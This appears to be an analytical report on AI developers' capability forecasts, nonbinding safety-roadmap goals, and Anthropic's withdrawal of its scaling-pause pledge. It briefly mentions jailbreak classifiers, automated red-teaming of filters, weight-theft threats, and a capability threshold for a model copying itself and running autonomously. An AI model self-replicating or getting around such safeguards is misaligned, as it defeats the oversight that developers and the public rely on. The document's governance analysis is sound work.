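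Todd gave AI a 7 per cent chance of solving such a maths problem by December 2027. That forecast scores 0.86, close to the worst possible score. Of Todd's five formal forecasts on the panel, three were within the stated range and two were much too slow.

The misses are less independent than they look. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, and Todd's forecasts often fell between the faster and slower trends. The faster trend held, so many forecasts failed for the same reason. Redwood Research's 6 per cent relied partly on a similar extrapolation, which predicted three-hour tasks at the end of 2026, about eight months too late. This error is a reason to give Anthropic's forecast more than 6 per cent, though it doesn't show that the forecast is right.

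Forecasters can't correct for this just by making every date earlier. Most correctly expected no large effect on employment or economic output by now. A 2021 analysis described by Open Philanthropy even found weak, inconclusive evidence that Metaculus forecasts tended to date progress too early.

The developers' record looks worse under a stricter test, which is whether predictions came true by their deadlines. The AI Forecast Ledger's website, *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), applies this test to prominent predictions. By September 2026 it had settled five and counted one as correct. Five hand-picked predictions are too few to support a percentage, and one of the four misses was about radiologists. The Ledger and Todd can both be right, because a result that takes twelve months instead of six misses its deadline but is a small error on a scale of decades. The size of the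 error matters more for safety planning. A company that expects a dangerous ability six months too soon pays for safeguards early, while one that expects it two years too late has none when it needs them.

One of the Ledger's misses shows that a forecast can have a date and a figure and still be hard to judge. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. He didn't specify whose code, or whether throwaway scripts counted. In *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?*, Redwood Research charitably applied the prediction to Anthropic alone and still doubted that it had come true. *2025 in AI predictions*, a public list of such claims, marked it "False in the relevant sense", and a reader then questioned what Amodei had meant.

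Forecasters can grade themselves on measures they chose in advance. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in 2025, included many dated figures for that purpose. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events and found that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace, a figure they later raised to about 75 per cent. They also disclosed that averaging over individual predictions instead of categories would have given a more flattering result.

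### Forecasting what the company is building

Developers forecast events that they help to cause. OpenAI decides how much computing power to spend on its next coding model and what to train it on, so its forecasts of hacking ability partly reflect its own plans. This inside knowledge may help explain why company leaders did relatively well in Todd's comparison.

A capability forecast can also be a business aim. In 2025 OpenAI gave March 2028 as its date for automated AI research. Jakub Pachocki, its chief scientist, described such dates as "internal goals" and added that "we absolutely may be quite wrong about them". Redwood Research couldn't tell to what extent the date was a prediction. This matters if progress is slow, because OpenAI should then push back a forecast but could keep a goal and hire more researchers to meet it.

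Publishing a forecast can also change what happens. A company that predicts powerful AI within two years may attract the money and staff to build it. Anthropic attached its 2025 forecast to a request that the US government aim for 50 gigawatts of new power for the AI industry by 2027. Supplying that power would have made the forecast more likely to come true. The same submission asked the government to build up its capacity to test models, including Anthropic's, for security risks, so self-interest doesn't explain all of it. But readers have good reason to want evidence for a forecast when its author benefits from being believed.

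Warnings can prevent the harm they predict. If OpenAI predicts a wave of AI-assisted attacks and companies repair their systems in response, the attacks may fail and the prediction will look wrong. Developers can reduce this problem by forecasting what a model will be able to do separately from the harm people will do with it, because a model's abilities depend less on how the public responds.

Developers can also make forecasts conditional. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of asking how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. A developer could give one probability for reaching a threshold if it trains its next model as planned and another if it halves the computing power. If it then halved the computing power, readers would score only the second forecast. Alexander reports that AI systems now match or beat the best human forecasters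 on ordinary questions, so a developer could also cheaply publish an outside AI system's estimate beside its own. That estimate would not draw on the company's confidential information, but it would also not be influenced by the company's need to raise money.

Optimism is more dangerous in forecasts about safety than in forecasts about capability. TIME reported that Legg once estimated a 70 per cent chance that by 2028 he and others would have worked out how to make powerful AI behave as its creators intend. If developers build powerful AI on schedule but this research is late, they will face the dangers without the protection the research was meant to provide. A company whose plan relies on both forecasts needs to specify what it will do if only the capability forecast comes true.

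### Why publish forecasts at all

Developers see unreleased models months before anyone else does, so their forecasts can give governments, customers and people who defend computer networks time to prepare. The European Union's code of practice asks signatories to estimate when their models will reach higher tiers of risk. A forecast can also prompt work inside the company. When OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group declined to class GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as High, it still recommended harder tests and faster investment in cybersecurity safeguards. Redwood Research thought Anthropic's 2025 forecast was very unlikely to come true, but gave the company some credit for making one.

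The main objection is that no outcome can prove a vague forecast wrong. If AI automates research in 2027, Anthropic can say it warned everyone, and if nothing of the kind happens by 2030, it can say it only called the event plausible. A forecaster who can gain credibility but not lose it has little reason to be careful, and readers learn nothing about whether to trust the next forecast.

Anthropic could replace "plausible" with a range such as "between 10 and 30 per cent by July 2027". This would help a government decide how much to spend on preparation, since it would plan differently for a 10 per cent chance than for a 60 per cent one. Anthropic could fairly answer that it doesn't know the probability to the nearest ten points, and that a disaster with a 10 per cent chance is worth a warning, but with a range it could express the same uncertainty and still give the warning.

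Developers can also forecast intermediate steps, so that readers can check their predictions before the final event. Redwood Research did this on Anthropic's behalf, working backwards from powerful AI in March 2027. On its timeline, AI would make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and about five times as fast by September, and would take over nearly all their work by December. Anthropic can measure that speed-up among its own staff, and could publish the figure each quarter beside the one it had predicted.

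## Targets in safety plans

A company wrongs nobody by missing a target, so it needs another reason to take its targets seriously. When Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026, it put its plans for new safeguards into the Frontier Safety Roadmap as "nonbinding but publicly-declared" targets. Seven of these targets have since closed, enough to start checking how well such targets work.

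### The case for goals that don't bind

Much of the reasoning comes from Holden Karnofsky, who helped METR develop the idea of safety frameworks and later led Anthropic's 2026 rewrite. He explains how a public goal can act as a forcing function. Once leaders announce it, anyone whose decision endangers it faces objections from colleagues and may have to answer to a senior manager. Missing the date embarrasses the company, annoys its leaders and shows up in performance reviews. Staff face these consequences even though the company has no obligation to anyone outside it to meet the goal.

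Karnofsky's main evidence is Anthropic's protection against jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Under the old policy, Anthropic had to stop its more capable models from helping novices make chemical and biological weapons. Its researchers built classifiers, AI filters that check what users ask and what the model answers. Engineers had to fit the filters into the live product and keep them fast and cheap. Other staff dealt with customers whose harmless requests the filters had blocked, decided who should be exempt, and made sure partners offering the models on other platforms ran the same filters. Karnofsky believes Anthropic wouldn't have reached its present level of protection without something very like the policy, though he is unsure whether the result was worth so much effort.

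Karnofsky calls the results in security mixed. The policy led Anthropic to build up its security work faster and to limit how quickly data can leave its systems, which slows down anyone trying to copy a model's weights. But staff disagreed about the goal. Some thought that even skilled employees with authorised access shouldn't be able to steal the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time they had. Others had a lower standard in mind, which he thinks Anthropic probably met even without the new limits. He also worries that the focus on weights drew effort away from routine security.

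The old policy's goals for still more capable models worked worst. People understood them to require protection against state-backed attackers, perhaps within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to achieve that without halting development or nearly halting it, and the urgency disappeared. He concludes that a public goal should be ambitious but achievable, just as he would run a five-kilometre race faster if he were trying for a personal record than for the world record. Anthropic therefore asked, for each roadmap goal, whether the people who would do the work thought it was doable.

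The jailbreak case is weaker evidence for non-binding goals than it first appears, because under the old policy missing safeguards could delay a new model. Anthropic had hoped this would make staff treat safeguards as requirements for training and launching models. Karnofsky replies that staff never sacrificed everything else to those requirements, and that most of the pressure came from everyone knowing the leadership had publicly backed the goal. That may be true, but the classifiers had both public backing and a possible delay behind them, so this case can't show which mattered more. Only goals without a release condition can show whether public backing is enough, and Karnofsky accepts that this question is still open.

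### Commercial pressure

Critics expect developers to neglect a goal that carries no penalty when it competes with a product. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) acknowledges that roadmap work "can be at cross-purposes with immediate competitive and commercial priorities". Under the old policy, a missing safeguard could delay a model, so the product team had a reason to help build the safeguard. Now, if the product team keeps its engineers off a security project, it delays only that project.

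In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi reads the new policy as "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". thezvi argues that everything depends on trusting the company, since Anthropic can change the contents at any time.

Anthropic has committed to "strive to avoid" making its goals less ambitious simply because it can't achieve them. Outsiders will find it hard to tell when it has broken this commitment, because a company without enough engineers for two projects can truthfully say it dropped one to prioritize the other.

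In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or investment for its roadmap goals. The results would still be targets, but Anthropic would be bound to put resources into pursuing them. One of Karnofsky's worries about binding promises is that they can force a company to pursue a result after it has found something more useful to do. A resource commitment would avoid this problem if Anthropic could move the staff to another safety goal. Williams and Freund still prefer the roadmap to the old policy's higher tiers of safeguards, which Anthropic had never clearly defined, because concrete near-term goals make its progress easier to judge.

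### The roadmap's record

Anthropic's *Previous goals* archives superseded wording, so readers can compare each result with the original goal. These are the goals that had closed by 19 October 2026.

| Goal | Date set | Target date | Stated confidence | Outcome | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Launch one to three "moonshot" security projects | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Apr 2026 | High | Two under way by 2 Apr | Replaced by the next two goals |
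| Secure research environment, Phase 1: list the parts needed, with rough costs and timelines | 2 Apr 2026 | 15 May 2026 | None given | "Broadly achieved" by 30 Sept | Date moved on 5 May to 30 Sept |
| Prototype for proving which model produced an output | 2 Apr 2026 | 30 Sept 2026 | None given | Built | Renamed "inference verification" |
| Internal report on data retention | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Apr 2026 | High | Finished 29 Mar | No follow-up goal; removed 5 May |
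| Policy proposals for governments | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 July 2026 | None given | Published, dated June | Two new policy goals set on 19 Oct |
| Upholding Claude's Constitution | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Oct 2026 | High for some parts, moderate for others | Partly done | Reworded 10 July; retired 19 Oct |
| Internal red-teaming as good as the bug bounty | 19 Feb 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | Moderate | Met 6 Oct | Removed 19 Oct |

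Five goals remain open. Anthropic had made no further changes to the list by 24 November.

| Open goal | Date set | Target date | Later change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy proposal on embedded outside evaluators | 19 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 | None |
| Policy framework on the pace of AI development | 19 Oct 2026 | 15 Jan 2027 | None |
| Fully automated attack investigations | Feb 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | Date unchanged |
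| "Eyes on everything" inside the company | Feb 2026 | 1 Jan 2027 | Date unchanged |
| "Leveling up" security across the board | Feb 2026 | 1 July 2027 | Two areas added on 19 Oct |

Anthropic's goal for red-teaming, which means attacking one's own safeguards to find their weaknesses, produced the best result for Karnofsky's argument. No release depended on the goal, and Anthropic had only moderate confidence of reaching it. In February the company also set a test, which was to write a report judging whether its internal findings were "more substantial in aggregate" than those from its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find jailbreaks. Anthropic then built an automated system and compared it with the best human submission on eight questions for each of three generations of its filters. The system won 23 of the 24 comparisons and tied the other. It took one or two days, while the bounties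 had taken weeks or months.

Anthropic's comparison doesn't fully match the original goal. It covered only the company's filters for biological weapons, although the goal also mentioned chemical ones, and beating the best submission on each question is not quite the same as beating everything that hundreds of participants found between them. Nobody knows whether Anthropic would have built the system without a public goal, since an automated tester that saves months of work would appeal to any developer.

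By contrast, Anthropic postponed the secure research environment by four and a half months, ten days before its first deadline, to free people for "leveling up", its broad programme of security improvements. It argued that this would do more for safety, and said early discussions had left it sceptical that isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototype environments, listed the controls it needed, and planned to run some of its models in isolated environments "in the near future". The project seems to have made Anthropic more optimistic about isolation, which is a good reason to have continued it. Anthropic chose between two security projects, so the delay isn't evidence that it put commercial work first. But it does show how easily a developer can move a date when it only has to publish a paragraph explaining the change. For part of the summer,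 the roadmap also gave the wrong new date, 15 September, which Anthropic corrected on 29 July.

Some customers have agreements under which Anthropic keeps none of their data, which makes misuse harder to detect. Anthropic's data-retention goal was to write an internal report on this problem. This was an easy goal, and Anthropic met it three days early. In its summary of the goal, Anthropic said it would then set new ones, but the details also allowed it to announce that it would not. On 5 May it announced that it would not set new goals, explaining that it was starting a major project on data retention and that "other internal processes" would provide the pressure. If they do, the project may go well, but outsiders no longer have a date by which to judge it.

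The open goal on the pace of AI development has a similar alternative. Anthropic will publish either a proposal or an explanation of why it decided against one, so it can hardly miss the goal unless it publishes neither.

The Constitution goal is harder to grade because it had several parts. Claude's Constitution is the document in which Anthropic sets out how it wants its models to behave. The company kept the public version up to date and used interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings, in its alignment assessments. It had also planned to check a representative sample of its training data against the Constitution. It did this at first, but stopped doing it routinely after finding nothing that existing reviews had missed. It had planned to "thoroughly red-team" its arguments that its models are aligned, for example by testing its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned.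 It did some of this, "though not as extensively as we had intended".

It is sensible to drop a check that finds nothing, but the red-teaming fell short of its goal. In February Anthropic had expressed only moderate confidence in the interpretability parts of the assessment goal, which it achieved. It had expressed high confidence in the other parts, which seem to include this red-teaming. Since 19 October the roadmap has had no dated goal for alignment, one of its four areas, although Anthropic still says it expects to have systematic alignment audits in place as its models advance.

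### Who grades the goals

Anthropic says it has achieved six of the seven closed goals. A grader who held it to each goal's first date and full wording would probably count five, leaving out the secure research environment and the Constitution. Williams and Freund point out that the company sets its own goals, judges its own progress and decides what to redact.

Anthropic's policy requires it to maintain the roadmap and report on it, but not to meet the goals. Each Risk Report must cover changes to the roadmap and any goals the company missed, so the next one, due by February 2027, should address the Constitution goal. All full-time employees can read the unredacted roadmap, and some of them would notice a false claim of success. But the yearly outside review covers only procedure, so a reviewer could confirm that the company published its updates without judging whether the red-teaming was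 thorough.

The wording of Anthropic's grades also matters, because few readers will check the details. In the October update, Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the substantive components" of the secure environment goal and disclosed that it had not focused on matching physical security controls. The status line in the archive omits this qualification and reads "Completed September 30, 2026". For the other moonshot, Anthropic wrote that it had "broadly achieved the second goal in full", which leaves it unclear whether anything was missing.

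"Retired" is worse for the record because it isn't a grade. The Constitution goal was due on 1 October, and Anthropic retired it 18 days later, when it could already have said which parts it had met. A patient reader can work this out from Anthropic's candid explanation. But someone who counts status lines will find completed goals and a retired one but no missed ones, however many goals Anthropic retires in future. Anthropic could avoid this by grading each goal against its original wording before removing it, and only then saying whether the goal was still worth pursuing.

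Outside graders may become available. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team was starting to receive access like an employee's and would publish the results of its risk assessments. A month earlier, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) had described such evaluators as able to verify that a company "is keeping its safety commitments". With this access they could also grade roadmap goals, including the parts the public can't read. But Anthropic acknowledged that there were still no standards for what these evaluators should see or how they should report it.

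### What a missed target proves

Suppose a company sets five goals and has a 70 per cent chance of meeting each, which is one reasonable reading of "ambitious but achievable". If meeting one goal doesn't affect the chance of meeting the others, the chance of meeting all five is 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 per cent. The chance of meeting at least three is the sum of the chances of meeting exactly three, four and five, or about 84 per cent.

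(10 × 0.7³ × 0.3²) + (5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3) + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 = 0.837

So the company has an 84 per cent chance of meeting three or more of its targets, and an 83 per cent chance of missing at least one. A journalist who treated a single miss as a failure of the whole plan would report failure at about five in six such companies, even though they had all performed as well as they had hoped.

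Several misses are more informative. The company would meet two goals or fewer only 16 per cent of the time. If its real chance on each goal were 50 per cent, it would do that badly half the time, or about three times as often. A company that meets every goal year after year has probably set easy ones or graded itself generously.

Anthropic's results on its seven closed goals are consistent with this. If each goal had a 70 per cent chance of being met, Anthropic would expect to meet 4.9 of them, close to the stricter grader's count of five, and would meet six or more about a third of the time. Neither grader's count shows that Anthropic is unusually good or bad at meeting its goals, and the choice of grader affects the count as much as luck does.

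Real goals are rarely independent. A security breach that occupied the whole engineering staff could cause the company to miss all five. In the extreme case, if the five succeed or fail together, the company has a 70 per cent chance of meeting them all and a 30 per cent chance of meeting none. Goals can also compete, as when Anthropic delayed one security project to speed up another. Readers can't properly calculate these odds for Anthropic without its own probabilities, and "moderate confidence" and "highly confident" are as hard to score as forecasts that call an event "plausible".

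### OpenAI's research intern

OpenAI has published dated goals for what its models will be able to do. On a livestream in October 2025, its chief executive, Sam Altman, set goals of an automated AI research intern by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028.

Journalists reported these dates in at least three ways. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push* treated them as targets that OpenAI was "aiming" for. The Information called them a "very specific prediction". The headline of Bellan (2025), *Sam Altman says openai will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028*, uses "will", which readers could take as a forecast or a promise, while the story describes the company as "tracking toward achieving" its goals. The headline alone gives a much firmer impression than the "internal goals" that Pachocki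 described.

When the first target date arrived, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) stated on 6 September 2026 that the company had reached the goal "according to our measurements". It defined a research intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

OpenAI's research organisation was using AI agents heavily by mid-August. The agents were doing 3.1 eight-hour days of work for every day worked by a human there, and the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at the prices customers pay. Researchers were also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, although OpenAI notes that it also had more computing power.

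These figures show that researchers find the agents useful, but there is less evidence that the agents can complete tasks, as an intern must. OpenAI reports that success rates generally rose between January and July. Over the latest six months, however, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a human four to eight hours. Such intervention is compatible with working "under human direction", as human interns do, but a task lasting several days is much harder. OpenAI didn't specify which measurements showed that it had reached the goal, or what success rate it had required on the longer tasks.

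Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) observed that OpenAI had set the goal, defined it, measured the result and published the grade. Fortune (2026) attributed the result to OpenAI's "own metrics". Other outlets reported the result less critically. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it has built an 'automated research intern'* took it as confirmation that the larger project was "on schedule", while Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* was more cautious, saying the company "hopes" to meet the 2028 date.

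Reaching the first goal is weak evidence that the second will be reached. An intern carries out tasks that others define, whereas the automated researcher, as Fortune describes it, would set its own research questions. In OpenAI's data, agents have done more of every kind of research work since January, but high-level planning was still a tiny share of their output.

Anthropic's red-teaming goal was easier to check, although Anthropic also graded itself. It chose the test before it had a result, and it published the number of wins, which outsiders can dispute. OpenAI could do the same for its 2028 target by publishing a set of research problems, how much human help it will allow, and what share of the problems the system must solve.

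A public deadline also has different effects when the goal is a capability rather than a safeguard. It helps a company put off distractions, but the company may put off safety work too. OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to get safely all the way to AI that improves itself, and it says it will slow or stop development if continuing would pose an unacceptable risk. If it paused for that reason and didn't finish the automated researcher until 2029, it would have been right to miss its target. A delay in meeting a target for better safeguards leaves people less protected for longer.

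## Commitments and the clauses that let a developer out

People who rely on a developer's commitment need to know in advance when the developer may withdraw it. Safety plans let a developer out of a commitment through either an escape clause, which allows it to set the commitment aside in named circumstances, such as a rival's recklessness, or a revision clause, which allows it to rewrite the plan. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has had both. In February 2026, Anthropic used the revision clause to withdraw the policy's best-known promise, to stop building more capable models if its safeguards fell behind.

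### The 2023 pledge

In the policy's first version, Anthropic sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the safety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at ASL-2. A model would reach ASL-3 if it substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed early signs of being able to copy itself and keep running on its own. Each higher level required tighter security and stricter controls on use. Anthropic wrote in bold type that the scheme meant it would "commit to pause the scaling" of its models, delay the release of new ones, or both, if it became able to build stronger models before it could meet the safety requirements for them.

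Anthropic also described how a pause would work. It would test a model for dangerous abilities every three months and whenever the model's "effective compute" (a measure of training that counts better methods as well as more computing power) had grown fourfold. If a model triggered one of these tests before the next level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would stop training and investigate. After a false alarm, it would write better tests and update the policy before continuing. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until Anthropic had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down the weights and its executives would decide whether to delete them. Anthropic also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause.

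The escape clause was narrow. Anthropic could imagine "a substantial loosening of these restrictions" in an "extreme emergency", for example if a rogue state was building AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent, and AI could help to prevent it. Anthropic would act only in consultation with governments, and present its case publicly as far as it could. Ordinary competition didn't qualify. In a footnote on assigning levels, Anthropic wrote that if other companies' models pose a catastrophic risk, that "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to".

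The revision clause was much broader. Anthropic could change any part of the policy if its board approved the change after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust and the company published the change before acting on it. Anthropic expected most changes to be "incremental", such as adding a level or adjusting a test.

### How the rules loosened before 2026

Anthropic kept the pledge in version 2 of the policy, from October 2024, but gave itself more ways to avoid a pause. By version 2.2, Anthropic would first look for interim measures that gave the same assurance as the missing safeguards, such as blocking some answers or moving the weights to an isolated network. It still promised to pause the training of any new model at least as capable as one that lacked the required security. But it said more drastic steps, such as withdrawing a model or deleting its weights, "should rarely be necessary".

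Version 2 also had a wider escape clause, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes. The first version had required something like a rogue state about to cause a catastrophe. Under version 2, Anthropic could lower its required safeguards if another leading developer had passed, or was about to pass, a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic reasoned that it would then be adding little to the danger. If it did so, it would acknowledge the overall risk from AI systems, including its own, and invest significantly in persuading the US government to regulate.

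Anthropic also revised individual rules, sometimes just as they became hard to meet. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months, arguing that the shorter one led to rushed, poorer tests. On 14 May 2025, it excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats its ASL-3 security had to withstand, and it activated ASL-3 protections the same month. Anthropic said in the changelog that few employees could steal a model and that attackers were more likely to get dangerous help by tricking the public product.

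Both explanations are reasonable, and Anthropic published them. But a rule gives outsiders little protection if the company can relax it shortly before having to comply. Some revisions have instead tightened the rules. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its Risk Reports and to approve the reviewers.

### The promise to define the next level

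In 2023, Anthropic committed to "define ASL-4 by the time we reach ASL-3". It didn't define ASL-4 then because it expected any early definition to go out of date. The pledge to pause depended on this commitment, since Anthropic couldn't pause at a threshold it hadn't defined. In the more detailed wording, Anthropic promised to describe ASL-4 abilities, and the tests that would give warning of them, before it trained an ASL-3 model.

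Anthropic dropped this promise on 31 March 2025, in version 2.1. It explained that dangerous abilities didn't naturally come in discrete levels, so it would reconsider its whole list of thresholds whenever it upgraded its safeguards. In May it released Claude Opus 4 with ASL-3 protections. Critics accused it of breaking the 2023 promise, because its policy still had no public definition of ASL-4. An Anthropic employee replied that this was false, and that the policy clearly specified two ASL-4 thresholds: CBRN-4, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and AI R&D-4, for automated AI research. Anthropic had tested Claude Opus 4 for both before release.

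The reply is only partly right. CBRN-4 described an ability beyond ASL-3, which is much of what Anthropic had promised. But AI R&D-4 seems to have belonged to ASL-3 despite its number, because in the May changelog Anthropic discussed it among the thresholds that required ASL-3 security. The safeguards for ASL-4 were also missing. In February 2026 Anthropic described its higher levels as "largely undefined".

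The critics were holding Anthropic to wording it had withdrawn weeks earlier. They could fairly answer that few people read changelogs, and that Anthropic had withdrawn the promise just before it was due.

### Version 3.0 drops the pledge

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February 2026. In it, Anthropic separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, and put the most demanding safeguards among the recommendations, writing that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic also no longer promised to pause whenever its safeguards lagged behind its models' capabilities.

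Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If a careful developer stopped and the others carried on, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on advanced models. In the announcement, Anthropic added that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, so it had a weak case for asking others to act. Governments had also moved slowly, and some of the safeguards might be impossible for one company to build. RAND, a research organisation, had written that security strong enough to stop the most capable states was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined its higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the intent of the policy.

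Anthropic revised its policy instead of invoking its escape clause, and so avoided the conditions attached to the clause, such as campaigning for US regulation. It wrote that the situation it feared, in which it paused while others continued without strong safeguards, had not yet arisen.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that keeping the pledge until Anthropic had to use the clause would have left staff with two incompatible plans for future safeguards. He also expects that invoking the clause in the current political climate would have alarmed nobody and taught other developers that they could scrap such commitments once they became inconvenient.

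This differs greatly from the original idea. In METR's 2023 proposal for such policies, which Karnofsky helped to develop, a company that went ahead because of reckless rivals would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its work was no longer safe. Karnofsky now thinks the proposal overestimated how clearly tests would show when the work had become unsafe. Anthropic, for example, turned on its ASL-3 protections in May 2025 because it could no longer show that the risk from biological weapons was low, but more than nine months later, after a large controlled trial, it still couldn't show that the risk was high.

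### Did Anthropic break a promise?

thezvi believes that Anthropic "importantly broke promises, that people relied upon". The argument has four premises: Anthropic wrote that it was committed to pausing, its employees told outsiders that this was binding, people relied on what they heard, and Anthropic then withdrew the commitment.

Anthropic's 2023 wording strongly supports the first premise. The company used the word "commit" and described its main ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints". It wrote that its forecasts of what a model would be able to do, made before each training run, were "not hard commitments", so a reader could reasonably infer that the pause was a hard commitment. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, Anthropic called the pause commitment "perhaps the most notable aspect" of a policy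 it was "unilaterally adopting". It didn't mention there that it could revise the policy.

Williams and Freund, who analysed the rewrite for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), read the old text the same way. They write in their summary that Anthropic "committed to pause" if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place in time.

Anthropic says in its defence that it always planned the policy as a living document. It did announce in 2023 that the policy would evolve, and anyone who read the whole text would have known it wasn't permanent. But a reader told to expect mostly incremental changes would have anticipated new levels and better tests, not the removal of the central pledge.

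Karnofsky writes that the policy always had language "specifically flagging" that Anthropic might revise it to drop key commitments if other developers weren't keeping similar ones. This fits the competitor clause in version 2 but doesn't fit version 1 well. The emergency clause in version 1 concerned imminent catastrophe, and a developer can decline to make safety commitments without being close to causing one.

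Most of the evidence about what employees told people comes from Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong. He says Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company. He also cites a public exchange. A critic complained that the policy didn't make clear when Anthropic "would actually pause", and Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, replied that the conditions were "very clear", quoted the bold sentence, and accused the critic of not having read the document.

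Since the rewrite, Hubinger has maintained that he was only explaining what the policy's limits were, not promising that they would never change. thezvi finds this unconvincing, and the word "actually" in the critic's complaint is a good reason to agree, because it shows that the critic was asking about Anthropic's future conduct. Drake Thomas, another Anthropic employee, thinks the exchange is a poor example of a real problem. One sign that Hubinger was sincere is that he had predicted a substantial chance that the commitments would one day force Anthropic to pause, which would be odd if he thought they were empty.

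Thomas's admission is better evidence than the exchange, because it counts against his employer and himself. He writes that much of the text of the first version, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, presented "a much more ironclad view of these commitments" than the current policy does, and that this showed "pretty poor judgement". Habryka and Thomas both say that Karnofsky, by contrast, consistently described the policy as less binding. Karnofsky accepts that it was easy to get the impression that Anthropic was "binding ourselves to the mast", as Odysseus did to resist the Sirens, and adds that "Anthropic is responsible for that".

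It is harder to show how far people relied on the pledge. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an academic who studies AI risk, says Anthropic and its staff used it to dismiss critics, recruit people who cared about safety, and argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more willing to consider strict rules. He suspects it also helped attract investors, but can't confirm that. Thomas agrees the policy helped somewhat with recruitment but disputes the point about regulation. He thinks the aim was to make laws more likely by showing governments that such rules could work.

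Some people probably took jobs or softened their criticism partly because of the pledge, but nobody has shown how many. Some of the strongest complaints about relying on Anthropic's word concern a different alleged promise, that the company wouldn't push forward the frontier of AI capabilities. Some critics never relied on the pledge. The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, says he never had the slightest faith in it.

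Anthropic withdrew the pledge, although Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, denied making "any kind of U-turn". Karnofsky calls the move away from implied unilateral commitments the biggest change in version 3. Anthropic withdrew the pledge before admitting to any case in which it required a pause, so critics can't point to a model trained in open breach. But such a case seemed to be getting closer. Two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic wrote that it was becoming "increasingly difficult" to rule out that its models had reached one of its thresholds for automated AI research.

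A careful reader of the full 2023 text would have found a promise that Anthropic would follow the policy or openly revise it first. Anthropic kept that promise, since its board approved the new version and the company published it. The stronger promise, to pause regardless of what competitors did, came from Anthropic's publicity and from employees talking about the policy. People who received that assurance have a fair complaint, and Anthropic gave them no time to make it before the change took effect. By Thomas's account, though, staff had been able to follow discussion of something like version 3 since January 2025.

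### Whether the pledge was wise, and whether dropping it was right

A developer can be right to break a promise and still wrong someone by breaking it. Much of the public argument overlooked this, treating a broken promise as proof that Anthropic should have kept it, or a good reason for dropping it as proof that nobody had been wronged. A person who foolishly promises to lend a car to a drunk friend has made a promise, should not have made it, and should break it. The main participants in the dispute agree more than their tone suggests.

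| | Was there a promise? | Was it wise? | Was dropping it right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habryka | Yes, and employees described it as binding | No, Anthropic could never have kept it | Yes, but Anthropic should answer for breaking it |
| Hubinger | The policy gave clear conditions for a pause, which Anthropic could change | It depended on governments turning such policies into law | Sees version 3 as relying on transparency instead |
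| thezvi | Yes | It helped safety while it lasted, but Anthropic was bound to break it | More honest than pretending, though at a cost in trust |
| Williams and Freund | They describe it as a commitment to pause | Anthropic never clearly defined the higher levels | They prefer the roadmap's concrete goals to those levels |
| Kaplan | Denies that the change is a U-turn | Unilateral commitments made little sense with rivals racing ahead | Yes |
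| Karnofsky | Anthropic gave that impression but kept the right to revise | No, it was too ambitious and too rigid | Yes, and it should have happened sooner |

Habryka calls Anthropic's old policy "obviously unworkable" and thinks the company was right to abandon it, but he also thinks people should hold the company accountable for breaking its word. He would like Anthropic to stop scaling up its models and campaign for a general pause. Even so, he thinks stopping merely because of the old policy would have been a mistake, because Anthropic would have looked as though it had accidentally committed itself to dropping out of the race and now wanted to hold everyone else back.

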